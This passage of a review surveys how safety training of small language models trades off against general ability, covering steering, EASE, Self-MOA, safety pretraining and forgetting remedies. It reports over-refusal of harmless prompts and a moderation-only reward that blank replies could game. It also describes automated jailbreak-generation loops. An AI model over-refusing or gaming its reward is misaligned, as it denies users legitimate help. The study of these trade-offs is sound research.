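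O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found their direction in another way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large list, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour. They trained one with 24,576 features, of which 32 are active at a time, on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter chat model. They then looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and tested which of them increased refusals. Their steering holds the best one at a constant value $c$:

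$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

where $f$ is the feature's natural value and $d$ its direction. The table gives percentages for two values of $c$ and for a system prompt that asked the model to consider safety before answering.

| Setting | Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
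| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Steering, $c = 10$ | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Steering, $c = 12$ | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Raising the steering strength $c$ from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 5 points. It also increased the refusal rate on safe WildGuard prompts by 28 points, lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and halved the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A small increase in strength can therefore badly damage a usable model, and a developer who checked only harmful prompts would choose the wrong setting.

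O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. Scores fell in every group of MMLU subjects, including mathematics. The model chose option C far more often than any other, and at $c = 12$ its MMLU score was only 11 points above guessing. The researchers say its text remained coherent overall, so steering mostly made its answers worse without making them less fluent.

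To test whether safety itself caused the damage, they repeated the experiment with a feature for Western philosophy. Steering with this feature made the model bring up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions and lowered benchmark scores at least as much as refusal steering had. The model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage thus seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. This control is as useful as a matched training run because it shows that refusing may not be what lowers scores after refusal steering.

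A shorter test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar results. Steering raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but it also raised refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. Scores fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K. The paper also reports that refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%, but the second figure is probably a copying error. It is identical to the steered model's GSM8K score before rounding, and no whole number of refusals out of 250 prompts gives 60.65%.

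### How much to steer, and when

Neither this experiment nor that of Li, Chen and colleagues measured how often steered text breaks down as the strength increases. The closest evidence is from Luo and colleagues, whose agents, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, collapsed far more often under the full intervention than when only the last input token was changed. The number of steered tokens may therefore matter as much as the strength. In models of about 1 billion parameters, perplexity rises with stronger steering, which is a warning sign, but none of these studies counted how often the text fell into loops.

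One advantage of steering over training is that software can switch it off for harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues propose using a classifier to decide when to steer. The damage to ordinary answers would then depend on how often the classifier flagged safe prompts. If it flagged 5% of them, and the model at $c = 12$ refused flagged prompts at the rate in the table, the model would refuse about 9% of safe WildGuard prompts, compared with 6% without steering and 68% with constant steering. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the safe prompts that a classifier wrongly flags are likely to be the ones the steered model refuses most often.

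## Trials of safety methods on models of 3 billion parameters or fewer

Several groups have trained very small models to be safer and measured how useful they remained. None of the main trials reported how often the models produced degenerate text, although some reported answer lengths, which give indirect evidence about it. The trials measured usefulness in very different ways, from exam questions to scores from a single reward model.

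### Reasoning only about jailbreaks

Shi and colleagues designed EASE for small models that have to answer quickly. It aims to make a model reason about disguised harmful requests before replying but answer everything else at once. They used the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), all of which already refused most plainly harmful requests.

They began with 10,000 plainly harmful requests in eight categories, each category with a written policy. They gave each request and the matching policy to a teacher, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before its answer), which generated reasoning and a reply. They filtered out harmful replies with Llama Guard 3, then trained the small model on the rest without the policy text, so it had to learn to reason as if it had been given the policy.

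A model trained this way also reasoned at length about ordinary questions, so Shi and colleagues added another round of training. They gave the original small model 10,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training data and collected the ones that drew harmful answers. The new training set contained:

- 1,500 of these jailbreaks, with the teacher's reasoning and reply
- 1,000 plainly harmful requests, with immediate refusals
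- 1,750 ordinary requests, with immediate answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model

Afterwards, the three models reasoned about 78% to 81% of the WildJailbreak test prompts and none of the questions in the general tests.

### What refusal training cost

Shi and colleagues compared EASE with plain refusal training and with deliberative alignment, a method that makes the model reason about every prompt. The table's figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the average number of tokens in an answer to a HellaSwag question.

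| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | None added | 42.8 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 29 |
| | Refusals | 23.3 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 30 |
| | Reasoning on every prompt | 11.7 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 317 |
| | EASE | 6.9 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | None added | 46.7 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 37 |
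| | Refusals | 18.5 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 27 |
| | Reasoning on every prompt | 11.2 | 63.5 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 331 |
| | EASE | 5.4 | 64.0 | 70.4 | 75.6 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | None added | 32.5 | 58.4 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 27 |
| | Refusals | 12.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 29 |
| | Reasoning on every prompt | 11.1 | 57.0 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 340 |
| | EASE | 3.4 | 57.2 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 33 |

Refusal training lowered every general score. The average loss over the three tests was 1.1 points for the smaller Qwen, 2.1 for the larger one and 3.0 for Llama. With EASE, the average losses were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 points. The smaller Qwen lost less than the larger one under refusal training, which does not fit the premise that the smallest models lose the most. But the two models are close in size, and a one-point difference between single training runs could be chance.

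The comparison also doesn't show that reasoning protected the general scores. Shi and colleagues describe the refusal data as consisting only of harmful requests, while EASE's data included 1,750 ordinary ones, which might have preserved the scores by themselves. Refusal training that included those ordinary requests would be the right control. Deliberative alignment beat refusal training on seven of the nine general scores, which is weak evidence that reasoning helps, but the paper gives few details of that method's training data.

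EASE's lead in safety may also partly reflect the choice of test. Its training used jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training set, and its advantage was most consistent on WildJailbreak's test set. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from online forums and other platforms, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gave harmful answers to 3.5% of prompts after EASE and 2.2% after deliberative alignment, though EASE did slightly better with the two 3-billion-parameter models.

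EASE's clear advantage over a model that reasons on every prompt is its shorter answers. On a phone that generates 20 tokens a second, a 317-token answer takes about 16 seconds and a 31-token answer takes less than 2. A user may care more about that delay than about a one-point drop on an exam.

The answer lengths also make frequent long loops unlikely in this test. If one answer in 100 had run on for 2,000 tokens, the average would have risen by about 20 tokens, but EASE changed it by at most about 5. This is weak evidence about emails, stories or long explanations, where a loop has more chances to start.

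A bigger gap is that Shi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. All their reasoning examples responded to harmful requests, so the small model was trained on none in which the reasoning finds a request harmless and ends in a helpful answer. It may have learned that reasoning leads to refusal. In one published example, a self-described novelist asks for a threatening letter to a minority group. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen writes that the purpose may be genuine, then declines. The prompt came from a jailbreak method, so the refusal was intended, but a real novelist might get the same reply.

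### Why the strongest teacher was not the best

Shi and colleagues chose the teacher by training copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on safety reasoning from different larger models and testing each copy on 250 jailbreaks. The candidates were three ordinary chat models, with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it.

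The reasoning models were better teachers than the chat models, even though the chat models had instructions to write out their thinking. Among the reasoning models, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the safest student, ahead of the 32-billion one and DeepSeek-R1 itself. Shi and colleagues suggest that a very small model can't follow reasoning too far beyond its ability.

There was also a lower limit on the teacher model's size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher sometimes wrote harmful replies, and its student did markedly worse even after Llama Guard had removed those replies. A filter that checks only the final reply can evidently let poor reasoning through.

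A gap in ability is a plausible explanation, but teachers also differ in the length and style of their reasoning, and the test did not separate these factors. A researcher could check the effect of length by shortening DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before training. With 250 prompts, a safety rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences between teachers may be noise. The test also scored only safety, so a teacher that taught the student to refuse more requests of every kind would have scored higher.

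### When a blank reply earns full marks

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, also taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model to reason about safety, but they relied mainly on reinforcement learning. After a light round of imitation on about 3,600 examples from DeepSeek-R1, the model practised on new prompts and received a reward for each answer. For a harmful prompt, the safety reward was:

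$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_i s_i < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max_i s_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is an automatic moderation score from 0 to 1 for one type of harm, such as violence or harassment. The reward depends only on whether the answer contains harmful content, so a careful refusal, an unrelated remark about cocktails and a blank reply can all receive the full reward of 1.

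In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off, answers became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests, a failure that this formula makes likely. Kim and colleagues had warned that blank or irrelevant replies could also exploit the reward, but they mostly report refusals.

Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding harmless prompts, some of which looked harmful, and using a separate reward model to score the answers to them for helpfulness. They trained versions on mixtures with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. More harmful prompts made the model safer, but also made it refuse more of the harmless XSTest questions and reason less. Across these mixtures, their method balanced safety and refusals better than SFT, a variant of DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning.

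SFT did poorly here, but Shi and colleagues got good results with it on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The studies used different data and tests, so their results don't show which method is better. Kim and colleagues' model also reasoned on every prompt. On one set of sensitive requests, its reasoning averaged 290 to 457 tokens, depending on the topic, which would be slow to generate on a phone.

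For comparison, Kim and colleagues retrained a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with Circuit Breaker after removing the XSTest questions from its training data. The model had a high refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts because it produced gibberish, which the automatic scorer counted as refusal.

### An automated loop and its 12.41% gain

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, tried to avoid using any human labels. Their method, Self-MOA, repeatedly attacks a small model and trains it on the results. They applied it to the chat versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion), Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 (1 billion each). Before starting, they removed much of the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 harmful questions with harmful answers.

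Each round of the loop works as follows:

1. One model writes new variations of known harmful prompts, and another disguises their purpose.
2. The small model answers each disguised prompt several times.
3. Llama Guard 3 scores the answers for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter model scores them for helpfulness.
4. The software pairs more and less helpful answers to the same prompt, keeping pairs whose helpfulness or safety scores differ enough.
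5. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the small model trains on them. The next attacks target the updated model.

After 15 rounds, the models had gone through between five and eight stages of training. The loss is a variant of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_h) - \Delta(y_u) - w\,(s(y_h) - s(y_u))\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_h$ is the more helpful answer in a pair and $y_u$ the less helpful one, $\Delta$ is the shift in an answer's log-probability, $s$ is its safety score, and $w$ is 0.99. Saha and colleagues chose a weight of only 0.01 for helpfulness, but they dropped it from the formula because dividing by it caused very large updates. As printed, the loss always falls when the log-probability of the more helpful answer rises relative to the other's, and the safety scores change only how strongly training favors the more helpful answer. The method therefore seems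 to depend on the helpfulness scorer often rating a constructive refusal above a harmful answer.

In their abstract, Saha and colleagues report that Self-MOA improved safety by 12.41% while preserving helpfulness, but they don't specify the comparison. The closest figure in the results is a 12.3% improvement over the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples, measured on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful prompts. Compared with the models that had lost their safety training, the improvement was 35.0% on SALAD-Bench and 41.2% on six smaller sets. Neither comparison shows whether Self-MOA would improve the released models, which most developers start from, and Saha and colleagues caution that results may differ for those models.

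After Self-MOA, helpfulness on benign prompts was 4.1% lower than before, so "preserved" is too generous a description. It was 0.7% higher than after training on the human-labelled data, which had also lowered it. These figures come from 150 prompts in two sets. Saha and colleagues also list the 250 harmless XSTest questions among their tests, but their discussion of benign prompts omits the results, so over-refusal remains largely unexamined.

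The helpfulness scores in these tests came from a reward model built on GPT-2 Large, a very old and limited model. The scores have no natural zero, so percentage changes are hard to interpret. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 is 5%, but adding 8 to every score would make it a fall from 10.0 to 9.9, or 1%. A few refusals or looping answers also might not show up in the averages, and Saha and colleagues capped every answer at 256 tokens.

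The human ratings don't fill this gap. They cover 30 prompts per model from the safety tests, with one rater per answer. On average, the raters scored Self-MOA 7.9% higher for safety than training on the human-labelled data. Self-MOA scored higher for Gemma 2 and Qwen but lower for Gemma 3 and Llama.

Average accuracy on standard tests of general ability (HellaSwag, MMLU, Lambada and WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences) rose slightly during Self-MOA, from 55.7% to 56.1% across the four models. HellaSwag scores rose in every model, but scores on Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell in every model, by between 0.8 and 5.1 points.

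### A 350-million-parameter model and a single score

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained one version of OPT-350M with SFT, one with DPO and one with SFT followed by DPO. OPT-350M is a pretrained model that had not learned to follow instructions. The training data came from Anthropic and contained both harmless and helpful conversations, with a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt.

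The test used 50 prompts containing the words "kill", "murder" or "rape" and 50 ordinary ones. A reward model gave each answer a single score for overall quality. An answer to a violent prompt counted as harmless if it scored at least −3, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. Pant set these limits after inspecting samples.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
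|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

A quality score is a poor detector of harm because it can be low for other reasons. Any reply that scores below −3 counts as harmful, even if it is blank, and a broken reply that scores −2.5 counts as harmless. Pant acknowledges that the untrained model often gave empty or irrelevant replies, which distorted its scores. The limit of 50 tokens per answer would also have hidden any repetitive loop that started after that point.

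Each rate is based on 50 prompts, so the margin of error is about 14 points and none of the differences in harmlessness is reliable. SFT alone also scored higher on harmlessness than SFT plus DPO, contrary to the paper's conclusion that the combination was best on every measure.

The gain in helpfulness is too large to be chance, but the safety data may still have made the model less helpful than it would otherwise have been. The untrained model could barely hold a conversation, and the training data included many helpful conversations, which could explain the gain. To measure the effect of the safety data, Pant would need to train another version on only the helpful conversations.

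### A judge that refuses to judge

Menezes and colleagues made their 1.72-billion-parameter Portuguese model safer with SFT after their attempts to teach refusals with DPO had failed. They measured safety on 218 new harmful requests and over-refusal on 184 other prompts, which gave much narrower margins of error than Pant's. The model's estimated safety rate had a lower bound of 94.1%, above the upper bound for each of the four other Portuguese models in the comparison. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as they increased the share of general examples in the training data from 10% to 60%, and they identified 40% to 50% as the turning point.

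When they checked the evaluation, they also found that the judge, a language model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in the Portuguese MT-Bench, whatever the answer. The software dropped those questions from the average without warning, so the averages in the project's earlier reports covered fewer questions than stated.

The other problem was the prompt format. Before any safety training, they asked the model simple questions using the chat templates of other model families. When asked about photosynthesis, it described a photo. One answer to another question was only web forum formatting tags. None of the six answers was useful.

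### Teaching safety during pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, added safety lessons to the text used to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages to add context and explain the dangers. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

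They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag near it. When the finished model writes, the software follows several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half for which the model gives the tag the highest probability.

After pretraining, every version received the same instruction tuning, including ordinary safety examples. All of them then gave almost no harmful answers on standard tests. The differences appeared after further training on GSM8K's mathematics problems, which weakened the safety training. The table shows, as percentages, how often the models then complied with harmful requests and how they scored on general tests. Each row from the third onwards adds to the row above it.

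| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics training | Average of nine general tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 | 42.8 | 7.0 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 | 42.7 | 5.7 |
| Added rewritten harmful pages | 33.6 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Added refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 | 4.7 |
| Added warning tags | 8.4 | Not reported | Not reported |

Only removing harmful text from the training data made a 1.7-billion-parameter model less safe, perhaps because the model had not learned to recognise what it should refuse. Adding safety lessons roughly halved the attack success rate and left the average general score unchanged. This suggests that a model of this size can learn about safety early in training with little loss of general ability.

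The GSM8K score fell by a third, from a very low 7.0% to 4.7%, though the average does not show this. On two of the other tests, the models scored too close to chance for much of a loss to show. They scored 19% to 21% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing yields 20%, and 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%. The best safety figure, 8.4%, comes from the tagged model, which is missing from the benchmark table. The paper's claim of no loss in performance is therefore unsupported for the tagged model, the version it promotes.

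Maini and colleagues also tested 300 harmless prompts that touch on controversial subjects. The judge sorted responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. This is better than a single score, but there was no category for degenerate text. They report no increase in over-refusal in the results section but mention a modest one in the introduction.

It is harder to tell whether the loss of performance on ordinary questions depends on when safety training happens. Every version had the same safety fine-tuning at the end, so the experiment measures the effect of adding earlier safety training rather than moving it earlier. In the one comparison that did test timing, attacks after the mathematics training succeeded about 30% of the time when the warning tags were introduced in fine-tuning, compared with 8% when they were introduced in pretraining. Introducing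 the tags earlier made safety last longer, but Maini and colleagues don't report whether it also reduced the loss on ordinary questions.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave 1.7-billion-parameter models only safe text at first and introduced safety lessons at different points. General scores averaged 37.2% when the lessons began at the start, 36.7% when they began a fifth of the way through and 35.6% when they began after three fifths. A model that saw only safe text throughout averaged 36.1%.

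Starting early therefore didn't lower scores. Most of the apparent benefit came from TriviaQA, where scores fell from 12.7% with the earliest start to 5.8% with the latest. Without that test, the averages all lie between 40.5% and 41.3%. Timing may not be the reason for the higher scores, because the models that started earlier also saw more rewritten text. Sam and colleagues think the quality of this text may explain the difference.

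With ordinary sampling, the models that learned about safety earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. When the software used the warning tags to discard risky continuations, these models refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful.

### Learning to decline at 125 million parameters

Training a small model to decline some questions can easily lead it to decline others. In *slm-125m-dpo*, the Hugging Face user prajwal55 started with a 125-million-parameter model that answered legal and financial questions about a given passage, but made up an answer when the passage didn't contain one. The training was meant to teach the model to abstain in those cases, not to avoid harmful content.

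After one pass of DPO over 1,210 preference pairs, the model declined 60.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from none. But it also declined 26.3% of the questions the passage answered. A second pass made the trade-off worse, raising these rates to 66.1% and 34.7%. prajwal55 published the earlier version and describes it as unfit for use.

Word overlap with the correct answers, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.590 to 0.456 after the first pass. The questions the model wrongly declined can account for the whole fall. If a refusal scores about zero, the answers the model still gave averaged about 0.62, slightly higher than before. The model may have declined the harder questions, which would raise the average of the rest, but there is no sign that its remaining answers became worse.

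With DPO, how often the model declined questions depended on $\beta$, the setting that controls how far training moves the model. At 0.1, the model declined more than a quarter of the answerable questions. At 0.3 and 0.5, it stayed closer to the starting model and declined no questions. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, also failed to teach the model to decline, because PPO can only reward answers that the model already produces, and this model had never declined a question. The tests included no $\beta$ values between 0.1 and 0.3, and a value in that range might have taught the model to decline unanswerable questions with fewer mistakes.

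## Explanations of the loss and the experiments that test them

In prajwal55's tests, the choice of $\beta$ determined whether a 125-million-parameter model over-refused, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed at least five other explanations. Safety updates may overwrite older skills. Fine-tuning may train the model to imitate text it would never write itself. Harmless words in harmful training prompts may become cues to refuse. DPO may make the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model may become more likely to write it again.

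### Forgetting

Safety training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. If this causes the loss, general scores should fall as training continues, and limiting how much the weights change should preserve those scores.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on general conversations, then on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model generated several answers to a prompt and was trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Commonsense scores rose at first and fell later, so on those tests the harm came from training too long.

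The remedy that worked best was to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Weight averaging blends the model from before RLHF with the one after it, and $\alpha$ sets the share of the new model, from 0 to 1. All the remedies lost some reward in recovering general ability, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties for moving the weights. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. Using a different $\alpha$ for each group of layers improved the results further, and this version also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

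This is consistent with forgetting, but averaging partly undoes all the effects of training, so it would reduce the damage whatever the cause. The training data also mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the loss doesn't come specifically from safety training.

Gradient projection is a more specific test, because it removes only the part of a safety update that affects general tasks. Take a model with just two weights. Suppose the gradient of its general loss is $g = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the gradient of its safety loss is $s = (-5, 0)$. Training moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the ordinary safety step is $-0.1s = (0.5, 0)$. Projection first subtracts the part of $s$ that lies along $g$:

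$$\tilde{s} = s - (s \cdot g)\,g = (-5, 0) + 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-3.2, 2.4)$$

For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step.

| Step | Change in the two weights | Change in safety loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.5, 0) | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Projected | (0.32, −0.24) | −1.6 | 0 |

The projected step keeps 64% of the safety improvement and leaves the general loss unchanged. The general loss is guaranteed to stay unchanged only for small steps and only on the tasks used to compute $g$. If the unprojected safety step would have improved the general loss, projection removes that improvement too.

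In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to real models. They estimated one direction from 200 examples about helpfulness and another from 200 about truthfulness. They recalculated both every few steps because the directions shift as the weights change. The safety data had 10,000 examples.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, ordinary SFT raised the score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, from 44.8 to 90.5. It lowered the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, from 64.3 to 57.3. With projection, the two scores were 87.4 and 63.0, so projection prevented about four fifths of the IFEval loss with a slightly smaller gain in safety. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, IFEval fell from 67.3 to 57.1 without projection and to 60.3 with it, so projection prevented less than a third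 of the loss.

Sun and colleagues' summary figure is less informative than these scores. For Qwen trained with SFT and then DPO, they report that projection raised the average relative gain over ten benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. They advise reading the average together with the individual results, and they don't claim that forgetting causes the whole loss.

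Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the signals inside the model instead. A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$. If $K$ holds the inputs that the layer receives on general tasks, any update $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$ leaves its output on those tasks unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

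They collected $K$ from 1,000 commonsense, mathematics and coding examples, and allowed updates only in directions that these examples barely use. They then trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) by reinforcement learning, with a safety classifier supplying the reward.

The paper's most useful comparison keeps the learning algorithm fixed and varies the constraint. Without a constraint, training made the models safe but clearly lowered their general scores. A KL penalty protected the general scores but left the models much less safe than unconstrained training did. Projection preserved most of the safety gain and most of the general scores. This is better evidence for forgetting than the weight-averaging result, because the projected updates still trained the models for safety and left out only the directions that general tasks use.

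Without protection, safety training lowered the scores of two similarly sized models by very different amounts. DPO on safety labels cut Llama's score on GSM8K math problems from 75.4% to 62.6%, but Qwen's only from 81.7% to 80.7%. With the protection of projected training, Llama scored 76.4% and Qwen 82.0%.

Forgetting explains the loss of skill in mathematics or following instructions well, but it explains little about why a model would refuse a harmless question it can still answer. Neither projection study counted loops.

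### Text the model would not write

In SFT, a model learns to imitate the style and reasoning of its training examples as well as their content. If the examples come from a source other than the model, training also changes many habits that have nothing to do with safety.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, suggested this after fine-tuning reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, far more than small models have. They trained the models on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with either a short, fixed thought and a refusal, or a long chain of reasoning from SafeChain, a dataset written by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. One model, s1.1, averaged 63.4% on three reasoning tests before this training, 32.5% after the short refusals and 56.3% after SafeChain. But its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% after the short refusals, and only to 30.8% after SafeChain.

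Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered two of the models' scores by 7 and 8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The third model lost only 1 point, and it came from DeepSeek, as did the model that generated the data. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own writing. But the DeepSeek model also gained less safety than one of the others, and the remaining model became slightly less safe.

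Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested the idea on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, OPSA, has the model write its own answer to each prompt. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the same answer with an extra instruction in front of it. On harmful prompts the instruction asks for a refusal, and on benign prompts it asks for a helpful answer. At every token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. In its basic form the loss is:

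$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the extra instruction, $\pi_0$ the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the model being trained and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. Where the teacher and the model already agree, the loss is close to zero and the model hardly changes. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, their disagreement on harmful prompts peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially large on opening words such as "Sure" and "Here". SFT, by contrast, applies its loss across the whole answer.

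The comparison covers three kinds of training on SafeChain prompts: SFT on the original SafeChain answers, SFT on safe answers that the model wrote in advance (ThinkSafe), and OPSA. The table shows the change in average score across five tests of mathematics, science and coding, and how often the models refused benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Before training, no model refused more than 0.5% of those prompts.

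| Model | Reasoning before (%) | SafeChain (points) | ThinkSafe (points) | OPSA (points) | Benign refused, ThinkSafe (%) | Benign refused, OPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 51.7 | −12.7 | −7.4 | −3.7 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 61.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −0.3 | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 71.4 | −5.1 | −3.6 | +0.6 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.0 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
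| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 73.0 | −3.5 | −1.9 | −1.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |

OPSA preserved more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe in all five models, and in four of them it also led to fewer harmful answers. In the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, average harmful compliance fell from 65.9% before training to 19.0% after ThinkSafe and 15.4% after OPSA. A model this small can therefore become much safer while losing far less reasoning ability than the SafeChain result suggests.

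The mismatch explanation fits only part of the table. It predicts that training on a model's own answers should cause a smaller loss than training on SafeChain's, which was true of three models but not of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill or the largest Qwen3. ThinkSafe also made every model much safer than SafeChain did, so it may have changed them more. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in more than the source of the text. OPSA's teacher supplies a probability for every possible token instead of one correct token, and Fu and colleagues chose its refusal instruction from 30 candidates by testing which one made the frozen model safest. The study can't show which of these differences mattered.

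*EOPSA* (2026) points out two weaknesses in this kind of training. The teacher's guidance becomes unreliable late in an answer that has already gone wrong, and the extra instruction changes the teacher's style, so some of the training signal is unrelated to safety.

Every model refused many more benign prompts after OPSA than before, even though the teacher's instruction on benign prompts was meant to prevent this. Fu and colleagues used a repetition penalty to suppress loops on the coding tests, so we can't tell from those scores whether training made loops more common.

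### Harmless words as cues to refuse

A harmful request contains many harmless words, such as "steps", "cabinet" and "documents" in "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents." A standard refusal doesn't identify which words made the request harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested whether models learn to treat the harmless words as cues to refuse.

GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, the filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded these "triggers" in three stages, each less like the original. The table shows the percentage of prompts that two models refused before and after safety training that also included benign examples.

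| Prompt | Llama 3, 8 billion: before | After | Llama 2, 7 billion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Light rewording | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Some details removed | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details removed | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

The models refused less often as the prompts became less like the training data, which is what the explanation predicts. But even on the least similar prompts, Llama 3's refusal rate was 43 percentage points higher than before training, and Llama 2's was 28 points higher. Either very loose cues are enough to trigger a refusal, or the models also learned a general tendency to refuse.

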